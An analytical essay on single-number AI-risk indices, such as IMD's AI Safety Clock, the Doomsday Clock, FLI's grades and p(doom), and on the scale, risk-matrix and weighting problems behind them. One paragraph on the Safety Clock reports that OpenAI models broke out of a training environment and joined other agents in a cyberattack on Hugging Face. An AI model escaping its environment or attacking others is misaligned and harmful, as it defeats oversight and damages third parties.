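# Summarising AI risk in one number: indices, expert judgement and the problem of weights

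## The indices in use and how each is set

Artificial intelligence (AI) carries very different risks, from cyberattacks and new weapons to the loss of human control over AI systems. The evidence is spread across technical tests, incident reports, laws and company policies, and few people have time to read it all. Several organisations therefore summarise it in a single figure, such as minutes to midnight, a letter grade or a percentage chance of catastrophe. An index is a figure of this sort that represents the state of something with many parts. Its indicators are the separate things its makers take into account, such as how far AI systems can act without supervision. An index published as one value, with no range or distribution around it, is a single-point index. Most of the best-known figures on AI risk are of this type.

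### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched the AI Safety Clock in September 2024. A team at its TONOMUS Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation first set the clock. Michael Wade, a professor of strategy, directs the centre and speaks for the project. The clock covers only the risk from "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence". On the project's home page, IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the team defines this as a system that excels at cognitive tasks, works with a high degree of autonomy across many environments and can act on the physical world.

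The meaning of midnight has shifted a little. At the launch, IMD (2024) described it as the point when such a system could inflict significant harm on humanity. A year later, IMD (2025) described it as the moment when the technology could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. Wade, in an article for Time, called it a tipping point at which the technology could bring about existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. Harm, loss of control and a threat of extinction need not occur together, since a system could be out of anyone's control for years and do little damage.

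The dial covers the hour from 11 p.m. to midnight (IMD, 2024), which is presumably why Wade wrote in Time that humanity was "about halfway there" at 29 minutes to midnight. He also divides the risk into four phases (low, medium, high and critical), according to the Indonesian magazine InfoKomputer, and at the launch he saw the world passing from medium to high. Since then the team has moved the hand four times, always forward.

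| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in large language models; first experiments with AI agents; little reach into the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents; open-source models; ties between AI companies and the defence sector |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful open models such as DeepSeek; deregulation in the United States; companies putting commercial speed before safety |
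| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models; agents at work across whole companies; AI in weapons and humanoid robots |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four flagship models in 25 days; agents in mainstream software; military pressure on AI companies to drop safeguards |

That makes 11 minutes in 18 months. In early September 2026 the clock still stood at 18.

IMD sorts these developments under three indicators, which it calls dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI systems reason and solve problems. Autonomy is how far they operate without human input. Execution is their ability to act on the world, including infrastructure, social networks and weapons. IMD tracks all three because it thinks the danger comes from their combination. A system that can devise a complex strategy, pursue it unsupervised and carry it out could cause large-scale disruption, but even a very sophisticated and autonomous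 system poses a limited risk if it cannot execute its plans.

That last claim affects how the scores should be combined. Suppose someone rated AI at 9 out of 10 for sophistication, 9 for autonomy and 1 for execution. A plain average gives 6.3, well over halfway up the scale. Multiplying the three as fractions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) gives about 0.08, close to the bottom, which seems nearer to what IMD's reasoning implies. An aggregation rule is the stated procedure, such as averaging or multiplying, for turning several indicators, or several experts' answers, into one figure.

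IMD describes the inputs to its clock. A proprietary dashboard follows over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, the team adds desk research, and independent experts contribute assessments. The topics include chips, robotics, weapons, national laws and the safety policies of AI companies. IMD says it assesses voluntary guidelines differently from binding law, but doesn't say by how much. Somebody still has to decide how many minutes each reported event, such as the opening of a humanoid robot store in China, should move the clock, so the setting depends on judgement as well as the "hard data" that Wade, writing in Time, said it rests on.

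Publishing two kinds of weight would make that decision visible. An indicator weight is how much one indicator counts in the index; for example, execution might count twice as much as sophistication. An expert weight is how much one expert's answer counts in the combined answer. IMD gives neither on the clock's home page nor in its announcements of September and December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026. Those pages also omit the independent experts' names, their individual ratings and any aggregation rule. The September 2025 announcement includes comments from several named IMD professors but doesn't indicate whether they had a say in setting the clock. Its table of the clock's first year describes each dimension at each date in words, without figures.

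Readers cannot work out how much each development contributed to the two-minute move of March 2026. IMD (2026) listed some that pull in opposite directions. The European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, with fines of up to 7% of a company's global revenue. IMD says effective regulation can slow the hand or even reverse it, so the law may have made the move smaller, though it may also have had no effect. Meanwhile, the US government was pressing AI companies to remove restrictions on military use. IMD also mentioned job cuts at the payments company Block and the share of women's jobs at high risk of automation, neither of which clearly belongs under sophistication, autonomy or execution.

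IMD did name developments that might move the hand next, such as agent systems that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, or AI models that begin to coordinate with other AI systems. Something close to the second happened in July 2026. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment during an exercise and joined a large collective of other agents in a days-long cyberattack on the technology firm Hugging Face. By early September the hand had not moved. IMD may have decided that the incident fell short of its threshold, or it may not have made its next assessment yet, since gaps between moves have run to nearly seven months. Outsiders can't tell which, because IMD did not specify what level of any of these developments would move the hand.

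A reading of 18 minutes on IMD's clock is a rating, meaning a judgement placed on a scale of grades, levels or minutes. It is not a probability, which is a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that a stated event will happen. IMD deliberately separates the two. It calls the clock a metaphorical gauge and a signal of trends, disclaims any prediction, and dismisses most forecasts about artificial general intelligence as speculative opinion. Yet it also analyses a curated collection of those same opinions, and does not explain how a well-known scientist's percentage affects the clock's reading.

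It defends using opinion on the grounds that combined assessments from people with varied expertise are more accurate, especially when each assessor works independently. It also concedes that there are few, if any, true experts on this risk. If so, the choice of assessors matters a good deal.

As far as an outsider can tell, the clock works by editorial judgement, meaning its makers settle the figure by discussion and give reasons for it but state no aggregation rule. With a formula index, by contrast, anyone can recompute the figure from published inputs and a published rule. The technology site Gizmodo drew this distinction bluntly at the launch, pleading for an end to "inscrutable" doomsday clocks.

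### The Doomsday Clock

IMD borrowed the clock image from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, with which it has no connection. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a physicist from the project, drew a clock for the magazine's cover with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. She chose seven minutes because it looked good, not because of any estimate of the danger of nuclear war, yet every later setting has been a step forward or back from it.

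Eugene Rabinowitch, a physicist and the Bulletin's editor, set the clock himself until his death in 1973, when the Bulletin's leadership took over. Since 2008 the task has belonged to its Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear technology, climate science and global security, according to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026). The board consults other specialists and the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. As Gizmodo summarises the procedure, experts gather, discuss the state of the world and then set the clock. The Bulletin compares this to a doctor's diagnosis, in which the physician reads the test results, considers things that are harder to measure and reaches an overall judgement. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but the board has only one world to assess and so cannot learn from the outcomes of many cases as a doctor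 can.

The Doomsday Clock is also set by editorial judgement, though more openly than IMD's. With each setting, the Bulletin publishes the names of the board's members and a long statement of reasons, but no votes, weights or rule. The hand has sometimes moved backwards, most notably in 1991, when the Bulletin responded to the end of the Cold War and an arms-reduction treaty by setting it at 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been.

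In January 2026 the Bulletin's board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet. The Bulletin cited AI along with the nuclear arms race, climate change, the collapse of international cooperation, and the possibility of "mirror life", synthetic organisms built as molecular mirror images of natural ones. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) describes mirror life as a possible source of deadly pandemics. The Bulletin was concerned about AI's unregulated spread into military systems, the help it might give to makers of biological weapons, and its use in disinformation. Mawson's *'AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight'* (2026) reports that the Bulletin also objected to the Trump administration revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety.

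That headline is fair because AI was on the list. But without indicator weights, readers can't tell how much of the four-second move was due to AI. It may account for one second or three, or the board might have moved the hand just as far without it. There is also some double counting between the two clocks, because IMD cited the revoked order too, in its March 2026 announcement. So when both hands move forward within a few months of each other, the public has not received two independent warnings.

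The board normally sets the clock once a year, in January, so the setting may not reflect recent events. In late September 2026, Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, called AI an extremely urgent threat, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The clock was still at 85 seconds, a figure set eight months earlier, before that summer's incidents.

The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* notes that some critics dismiss the Doomsday Clock as a stunt built on subjective assessments, and that others warn repeated alarms will wear out their audience. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, from the newsletter fasterplease, adds that the settings have followed the anxiety of elites at least as much as the danger. According to Mint, the Bulletin says the clock is a call to action, not a prediction. That answers the charge of false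 precision, but it doesn't explain what someone who is not yet alarmed should conclude from four seconds.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, first published its AI Safety Index in December 2024. The index rates AI companies with letter grades instead of a dial. A panel of publicly named outside experts reads evidence on what each company does about safety and grades it in several areas, and the institute averages those grades into an overall one. This method is much closer to a formula than either clock's, though each grade still depends on judgement.

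Readers can check some of the evidence for themselves, such as whether a company has published a safety policy. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to call for extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they share no common benchmark. A grader can confirm that these nine companies have thresholds but must still judge how good each one is.

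Every company on the list could earn a better grade in a year when the overall danger grew, if their safety practices improved but their models' abilities improved faster. A high grade therefore would not mean that the world is safe, and the institute does not claim that it would.

### p(doom)

Many people in the field state a probability instead of using a scale. The half-joking label p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at "greater than 10% within the next decade", as Common Dreams reported. The same month, the Korea Times repeated an older estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton of 10 to 20 percent within thirty years.

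The two statements may disagree despite their similar percentages, because they cover different periods. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a 10% chance over one decade would grow to about 27% over three (1 − 0.9³), which is above the top of Hinton's range. But if Hubinger thinks nearly all of the danger falls in the next ten years, the two estimates could be close.

p(doom) estimates also cover different events and depend on different conditions. IMD's home page gives Hinton's estimate as 10% within thirty years if there is no strict regulation. It also lists Elon Musk at 20–30% for an "existential AI catastrophe" and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–15% for a "civilizational catastrophe". Many people could survive the collapse of a civilisation, so a person might consistently give 15% for collapse and 2% for extinction. A p(doom) without its event, date and conditions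 is not much more informative than a rating.

Some of the most alarmed people avoid numbers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in his personal capacity, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The article calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Christiano's timeframe is much shorter than Hubinger's or Hinton's. But one reader will take "a reasonable chance" to mean 5% and another 40%, so nobody will be able to say how accurate his estimate was after the six months have passed.

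Among the four kinds of figure, only p(doom) refers to a definite event, and then only if its author has named one.

| Figure | What is rated | By whom | By what rule | With what range | What event would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Clock (18 minutes) | Nearness of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence that could do serious harm | A team at IMD, with experts it does not name | None published | None | None named; midnight has several wordings |
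| Doomsday Clock (85 seconds) | Nearness of man-made global catastrophe from any cause | The Bulletin's Science and Security Board | None; discussion among the board | None | None; the Bulletin disclaims prediction |
| AI Safety Index (a letter grade per company) | Safety practices of AI developers | A named panel for the Future of Life Institute | An average of the panel's grades | None around the overall grade | None; readers can compare a grade with a company's published policies |
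| p(doom) (Hubinger: over 10%) | The chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | One person | Private judgement | A lower bound only | Extinction by the stated date, after which nobody could keep score |

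## What a reading on the scale means

IMD's 18 minutes and the Bulletin's 85 seconds are given in units of time, but whether they allow the same arithmetic as ordinary time depends on how each clock's makers assign the numbers. In ordinary time, twenty minutes are twice as long as ten, and the last two minutes of an hour are as long as the first two.

### Three kinds of scale

The usual terms for kinds of scale come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which defines measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the kind of scale determines which uses of the numbers make sense.

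An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 9 to 10. On an interval scale, equal steps in the numbers stand for equal steps in the quantity measured, though the zero is only a convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Renumbering that loses nothing | What it supports | Examples |
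|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | "Higher than"; medians | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a above zero | Also differences and means | Celsius temperature; calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences and proportions | x′ = ax, with a above zero | Also "twice as much" | Length; periods of time |

The third column gives Stevens's test, under which a result is sound if it stays true after every renumbering that loses no information. Calling 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10 degrees fails the test, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

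Comparisons of average ordinal ratings often depend on how the ranks are numbered. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number five ranks from "very low" to "very high", including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose one pair of experts rates a danger "very low" and "medium", while another pair rates it "low" and "low". With the first numbering, both pairs average 2. With the second, the first pair averages 2.5 and the other still averages 2. Both numberings keep the order of the ranks, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which pair is more worried. The median of an odd number of ratings avoids this problem, because the middle rating is the same under any numbering that keeps the order.

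Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to Stevens's whole classification of scales, partly because it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. But fruitful results can justify averaging only where someone can check them. A psychologist can check whether average test scores predict anything, but nobody has a comparable check for a reading in minutes to midnight.

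The time left until midnight on a wall clock is a duration, so it is measured on a ratio scale. To measure danger in the same way, IMD would need a procedure for showing that each of its minutes represents the same amount of danger, and neither its home page nor its announcements describe one. The cautious view is that its scale is ordinal, so a reading of 18 means only that the team considers the situation worse than it did at 20. The same caution applies to the scores for the three underlying dimensions, sophistication, autonomy and execution. Averaging them assumes equal steps, and multiplying them assumes a true zero for each. Krisper points out that engineers routinely make this mistake in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for rating the ways a product can fail. They multiply ranks from 1 to 10 into a "risk priority number", although multiplying ranks is meaningless.

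### The halfway point and the size of a minute

Whether 29 minutes to midnight is "about halfway there" depends on where the scale starts, which Wade did not say in *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*. If it starts at 11 p.m., as IMD's dial does, the hand had covered 31 of 60 minutes, or 52%. If it starts at noon, as a reader picturing an ordinary clock face might assume, the hand had covered 691 of 720 minutes, or 96%.

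The choice of dial also affects how far the clock appears to have moved. Between the launch and March 2026, the hand moved 11 minutes, from 52% to 70% of the way to midnight on the one-hour dial but only from 96% to 97.5% on the twelve-hour one. Even on the one-hour dial, a reading is unclear without a definition of eleven o'clock, which might stand for a world without computers, the state of AI in a particular year, or no risk at all.

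Calling a reading "halfway" also requires equal steps. Water at 50 degrees Celsius is halfway between its freezing and boiling points because every degree is the same size. IMD has twice moved its reading by two minutes, from 26 to 24 in February 2025 and from 20 to 18 in March 2026. If minutes are equal steps, the danger grew by the same amount each time. If what matters is the share of the remaining distance, the second move was larger, at 10% compared with under 8% for the first. If the scale is ordinal, the moves show only that the danger grew both times. In its announcements, IMD gives reasons for the moves but doesn't say how much change a minute represents.

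IMD does not forecast when the hand will reach midnight, but marking the dial in minutes encourages readers to work out a date. The hand would get there around August 2028 if it kept moving at eleven minutes every 18 months, but this calculation is worthless unless the minutes are equal.

### The Doomsday Clock's unused range

The Doomsday Clock has never been set earlier than 17 minutes to midnight. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, compared this to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. He argued that an alarm carries no information if every reading in almost eighty years has been one.

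The founders, though, had a scale of only 15 minutes in mind, according to the magazine's December 1991 editorial, reprinted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (2023). John Simpson, one of the founders, recalled that nobody expected to need more in their lifetimes. On that scale, the first setting of seven minutes was just over halfway to midnight. The hours Ball considered unused were never part of the scale, and the 17-minute setting was outside it.

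That answers Ball's arithmetic but exposes a different weakness. The board had to go off the dial when the news was very good, and it has had to use smaller units as the news got worse. In 2016, with the hand at three minutes, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* asked whether the next moves would have to be in seconds. Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) reports that the group switched from minutes to seconds in the past few years. In 1991 the hand moved by seven minutes and in January 2026 by four seconds, a move 105 times smaller. With under a minute and a half left, the board had little room to move in 2026, so it would be odd to conclude that the world had changed 105 times less.

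Perhaps, then, only the direction of a move matters, not its size. Defenders of the clock come close to this view. The Conversation accepts that the settings are subjective and imprecise, but replies that the clock is a metaphor and was never a risk assessment. University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) says the hands move forward or backward depending on whether anyone took steps to address the threats. On this view, the move from 89 to 85 seconds means that things got worse by an unspecified amount.

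Saying that risk has risen or fallen is an ordinal claim, so it requires fewer assumptions than saying that a reading is "halfway" along the scale. But the scale and the list of threats it covers must still stay the same between readings. For decades the Doomsday Clock tracked only the danger of nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, climate change and other existential threats were added later. By January 2024 the Bulletin was citing four sources of risk: nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI.

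Suppose a board scores nuclear danger at 6, then some years later lowers that score to 5 and adds AI with a score of 2. The total rises from 6 to 7, although nuclear danger has fallen. If the danger from AI is new, the rise is real. If it was there all along, the total rose only because the board started counting it. Without separate scores for each threat, a reader can't tell the two cases apart.

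The threats also run on different timescales. Scientific American observed that a nuclear war could devastate the world within hours, whereas melting the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more, so one minute on the clock could represent "anything from a day to a hundred years". If the nuclear danger falls while the climate worsens, which way the hand moves depends on how the board weighs one against the other. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* notes that the hand did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis, because the clock does not track day-to-day threats.

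So the reply works best over short periods. When much the same board reviews much the same list of threats from one January to the next, a change in the reading probably shows which way the board thinks the world is going. Direction alone cannot support the claim that humanity is closer to catastrophe than at any time since 1947, because that claim compares readings made by different people about different threats.

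### Grids of likelihood and severity

Nearness to midnight on the Doomsday Clock also combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. Many risk assessments instead give each hazard separate levels for likelihood and severity, then use a grid, known as a risk matrix, to turn each pair of levels into a single rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, even though likelihood and severity are assessed separately.

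For example, a risk grid might class likelihood and severity each as high or low. Both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the size of a risk is likelihood multiplied by severity. The grid rates a hazard "high" if both are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Size of risk | Rating on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (high) | 0.15 (low) | 0.09 | Medium |
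| B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.14 | Low |

Hazard B is more than 1.5 times as large as hazard A, but A gets the higher rating because it meets the threshold for likelihood, while B falls slightly below both thresholds.

For both hazards, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as in Cox's own example, which *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes. Among all hazards with that total, those rated "medium" have a risk below 0.125 and those rated "low" have a risk of at least 0.125. The grid therefore gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right. Cox called this "worse than useless". This problem arises when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, which Vatanpour and colleagues think is usual because people take more trouble to prevent serious harm.

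Krisper repeats an example from Cox and his collaborators, based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the standard, both leaks count as frequent, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as marginal or critical, so the weekly leak gets the higher rating. Yet in a week the first leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

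Moving the lines on the grid changes which hazards are misclassified but doesn't eliminate the errors. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Hazards with the same product of likelihood and severity lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity must be offset by a lower likelihood. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve always cuts through cells and some larger risks fall on the wrong side of an edge.

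To work out how consistent a grid can still be, Cox set three conditions: every risk in the top category (red) must exceed every risk in the bottom one (green), a small increase must never turn a green hazard red without an intermediate step, and equal risks must get the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets these conditions. Every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity is green, the cell with the highest of both is red, and the rest are yellow. This is awkward for catastrophes because, if the three likelihood levels are equally wide, a 10% chance of human extinction falls in the lowest one and the grid colours it green.

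How much harm this does in practice is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a larger grid on twelve infections that can pass through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. The grid still put the real infections in the right order across its low and medium categories, although it rated risks that differed a thousandfold as "low". The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated "medium" with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated "low". They advised letting a grid inform decisions but not drive them. That seems right for blood banks, which have measured frequencies to compare with the grid. Assessors of a catastrophe that has never happened have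 no such figures and are less likely to notice a reversal.

### What people understand by "likely"

A grid also depends on assessors meaning the same thing by its levels. Krisper gives an example from the international safety standard for cars. One level of exposure to a hazard covers situations that arise "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that arise once a month or more often for an average driver. A situation that arises six times a year could plausibly go in either, and words for probability are open to even wider interpretation.

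Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, discovered by accident that people can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds it expresses. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) he recalled a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 in favour of an attack to odds of 80 to 20.

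This was an informal poll among a handful of colleagues, but later experiments found a similar problem among ordinary readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines each of its likelihood terms with a numerical range, so that "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probability each of several sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended and varied with the readers' politics and beliefs about the climate. Printing the range beside the term in the sentence brought the answers closer to the panel's meaning and to each other. Budescu and other colleagues repeated the comparison in 24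 countries and 17 languages in 2014 and found the same pattern.

### Levels with numbers behind them

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace to assess individual AI systems. It uses six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Its likelihood levels are bands of odds for a stated period. An assessor traces how a scenario could unfold step by step, chooses the levels, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. If team members disagree widely, they revisit one another's reasoning.

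Wisakanto and colleagues use coarse bands, and suggest orders of magnitude, because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. If each band covers a factor of ten, two scenarios in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in likelihood multiplied by severity. A scenario one band higher in likelihood and in the same severity band may still be the smaller risk. Only a lead of two bands guarantees that it is the larger one. Readers at least know how large the error can be, which nobody knows for a two-minute move on IMD's clock.

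Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a single figure for a whole system loses critical information about how its risks differ. One output of their method therefore counts the scenarios in each cell of the grid, though another adds up the estimates. The spreadsheet that implements the method was an early version in its first user tests when they described it, so we don't yet know how reliable it is when different people use it.

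### What would make readings comparable

For readings to be comparable over time, the makers of a clock would have to fix what midnight means and write down what state of the world corresponds to each reading. IMD's descriptions of midnight have changed. When the makers add a threat to the list, they could publish two readings for that year, one with the old list and one with the new. They could also test whether the scale has drifted by giving the evidence from September 2024 to assessors who have not seen the original setting. If these assessors chose 20 minutes instead of 29, much of the later movement of IMD's clock would be in doubt.

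The mean of 18 minutes on IMD's AI Safety Clock and 85 seconds on the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock is about 9.7 minutes, but this figure is meaningless because midnight stands for a different event on each clock. Even when several experts rate the same midnight, the mean of their readings is meaningful only if each minute represents the same change in risk.

One way to make the minutes equal would be to tie them to a quantity that already has a unit. For example, 11 p.m. could stand for a one-in-a-million chance of a named catastrophe within ten years and midnight for certainty, with every ten minutes multiplying the chance by ten. A reading of 20 minutes to midnight would then mean 1%. A move from 20 to 18 would raise the chance to about 1.6%, and a move from 29 to 27 would raise it from 0.13% to 0.2%. Both moves multiply the chance by the same factor, but the first adds over half a percentage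 point and the second less than a tenth of one. Readers could then average several experts' readings or compare this year's with last year's, but IMD would have to give up its position that the clock is not a prediction.

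## Weights on indicators, and why there is no unweighted index

Even if IMD tied each minute on its clock to a fixed amount of danger, it would still have to decide how far sophistication, autonomy and execution each move the hand. Anyone who combines several indicators into one figure has to make this decision, even if they call the index "unweighted", because the figure can change only if at least one indicator influences it. "Unweighted" therefore means either that the makers count every indicator equally or that they have not stated how much each one counts.

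### Equal weights are still weights

The commonest aggregation rule is the weighted mean:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the score on one indicator and each w is its weight. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1, so three equally weighted indicators each have a weight of one third. Leaving an indicator out gives it a weight of zero. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does not cover what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, so that spending has no direct effect on a grade, however important it is.

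How an index's makers divide a subject into indicators also affects the weights. Suppose IMD split autonomy into two indicators, one for how long AI agents work unsupervised and one for how many tools they can use, then counted all four indicators equally. Autonomy would make up half of the index instead of a third, although nobody had decided it mattered more.

The standard guide to such choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It warns that if every indicator counts equally, a group with more indicators counts for more. It also points out that equal weighting is a choice of weights and can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others. There is still a practical case for equal weights, since they often predict about as well as carefully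 estimated ones.

Editorial judgement also involves weights, as when the Bulletin's board weighs nuclear danger against climate change. The members may not know what weights they are using, and those weights may change from year to year.

### Stated and effective weights

An indicator's stated weight is the w in the formula. Its effective weight is its influence on the index's movements, which depends on both the stated weight and how much the indicator varies.

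Take two uncorrelated indicators, each with a stated weight of one half. The first has a standard deviation (the typical distance of its values from their average) of 3, and the second has one of 1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of the index is:

(½)² × 3² + (½)² × 1² = 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5

The first indicator supplies 2.25 of the 2.5, or 90%. The index is therefore nearly a copy of the first indicator, although a reader who sees "50% each" would expect both to matter equally. Its makers could give both the same influence by weighting the first at one quarter and the second at three quarters, or by rescaling the indicators so that they vary equally.

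Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, examined the gap between the declared and actual importance of indicators in six indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two league tables of universities. They measured an indicator's actual importance by the share of the index's variance that the indicator can account for on its own. In many cases the two differed greatly. Often the makers of the index could not have fixed the problem by changing the weights, because the correlations between indicators ruled out the balance they wanted.

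For a clock, the variation that matters is over time. If AI agents improved greatly between two settings while robots hardly changed, autonomy would account for most of the move even if execution had the same stated weight. This is not a fault in itself, since an index should respond to whatever has changed, but it misleads readers who assume the stated weights show how much each indicator moved the hand.

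### Indicators that move together

An index can count the same development twice if its indicators are correlated. Suppose an index gives equal weight to three indicators with the same variance. If none of them are correlated, each accounts for a third of the index's variance. If the first two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is uncorrelated with both, each of the first two can on its own account for about 75% of the variance, because they carry nearly the same information, while the third can account for only 21%.

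In March 2026 IMD cited both the release of four flagship models in 25 days and the spread of agents through mainstream software. Better models make better agents, so if the team raised the index for each development, it might have counted part of the same progress twice.

Correlation between two indicators doesn't prove that an index is double counting. Cyberattacks and disinformation might both rise whenever models improve, yet do separate harm to different people, in which case both belong in the total. The makers of an index therefore have to judge whether correlated indicators measure the same thing or separate things with a common cause.

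### When a high score makes up for a low one

In a weighted mean, a gain on one indicator can always offset a loss on another, a property usually called compensation. This suits a household budget, where money saved on rent can pay for food, but it conflicts with IMD's view that even a sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it cannot act.

One system might score 0.9 for sophistication, 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for execution, while another scores 0.6 on all three. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average of the three scores, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product.

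| System | Sophistication | Autonomy | Execution | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant but nearly powerless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Moderate throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the nearly powerless system as the more dangerous, and the geometric mean reverses the order.

Giving execution more weight would correct the ranking of this pair. With a weight of w on execution, the first system's weighted mean is 0.9 − 0.8w, which falls below 0.6 once w is above 0.375. But if the danger comes from the combination, as IMD thinks, a system that scores 0.1 for either autonomy or sophistication and 0.9 for the other two indicators should also rank below the moderate one. Each of the three weights would then have to exceed 0.375, which is impossible because they must add up to 1. No weighted mean can therefore agree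 with IMD's reasoning in all three cases, so the makers would have to use a different rule to combine the scores.

The geometric mean has its own drawbacks. It needs a true zero on every indicator, and a single score of zero makes the whole index zero, whatever the other scores are. An indicator's influence also depends on its level. For the nearly powerless system, raising execution from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the geometric mean from 0.43 to 0.55, while raising sophistication from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.45.

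In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. In one sense this limited how far a high score on one component could offset a low score on another. But Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, pointed out in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the change had also sharply reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries. A poor country with falling life expectancy could still improve its score through a little economic growth, a trade-off that few people would defend if they saw it written down.

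### How the AI Safety Index works

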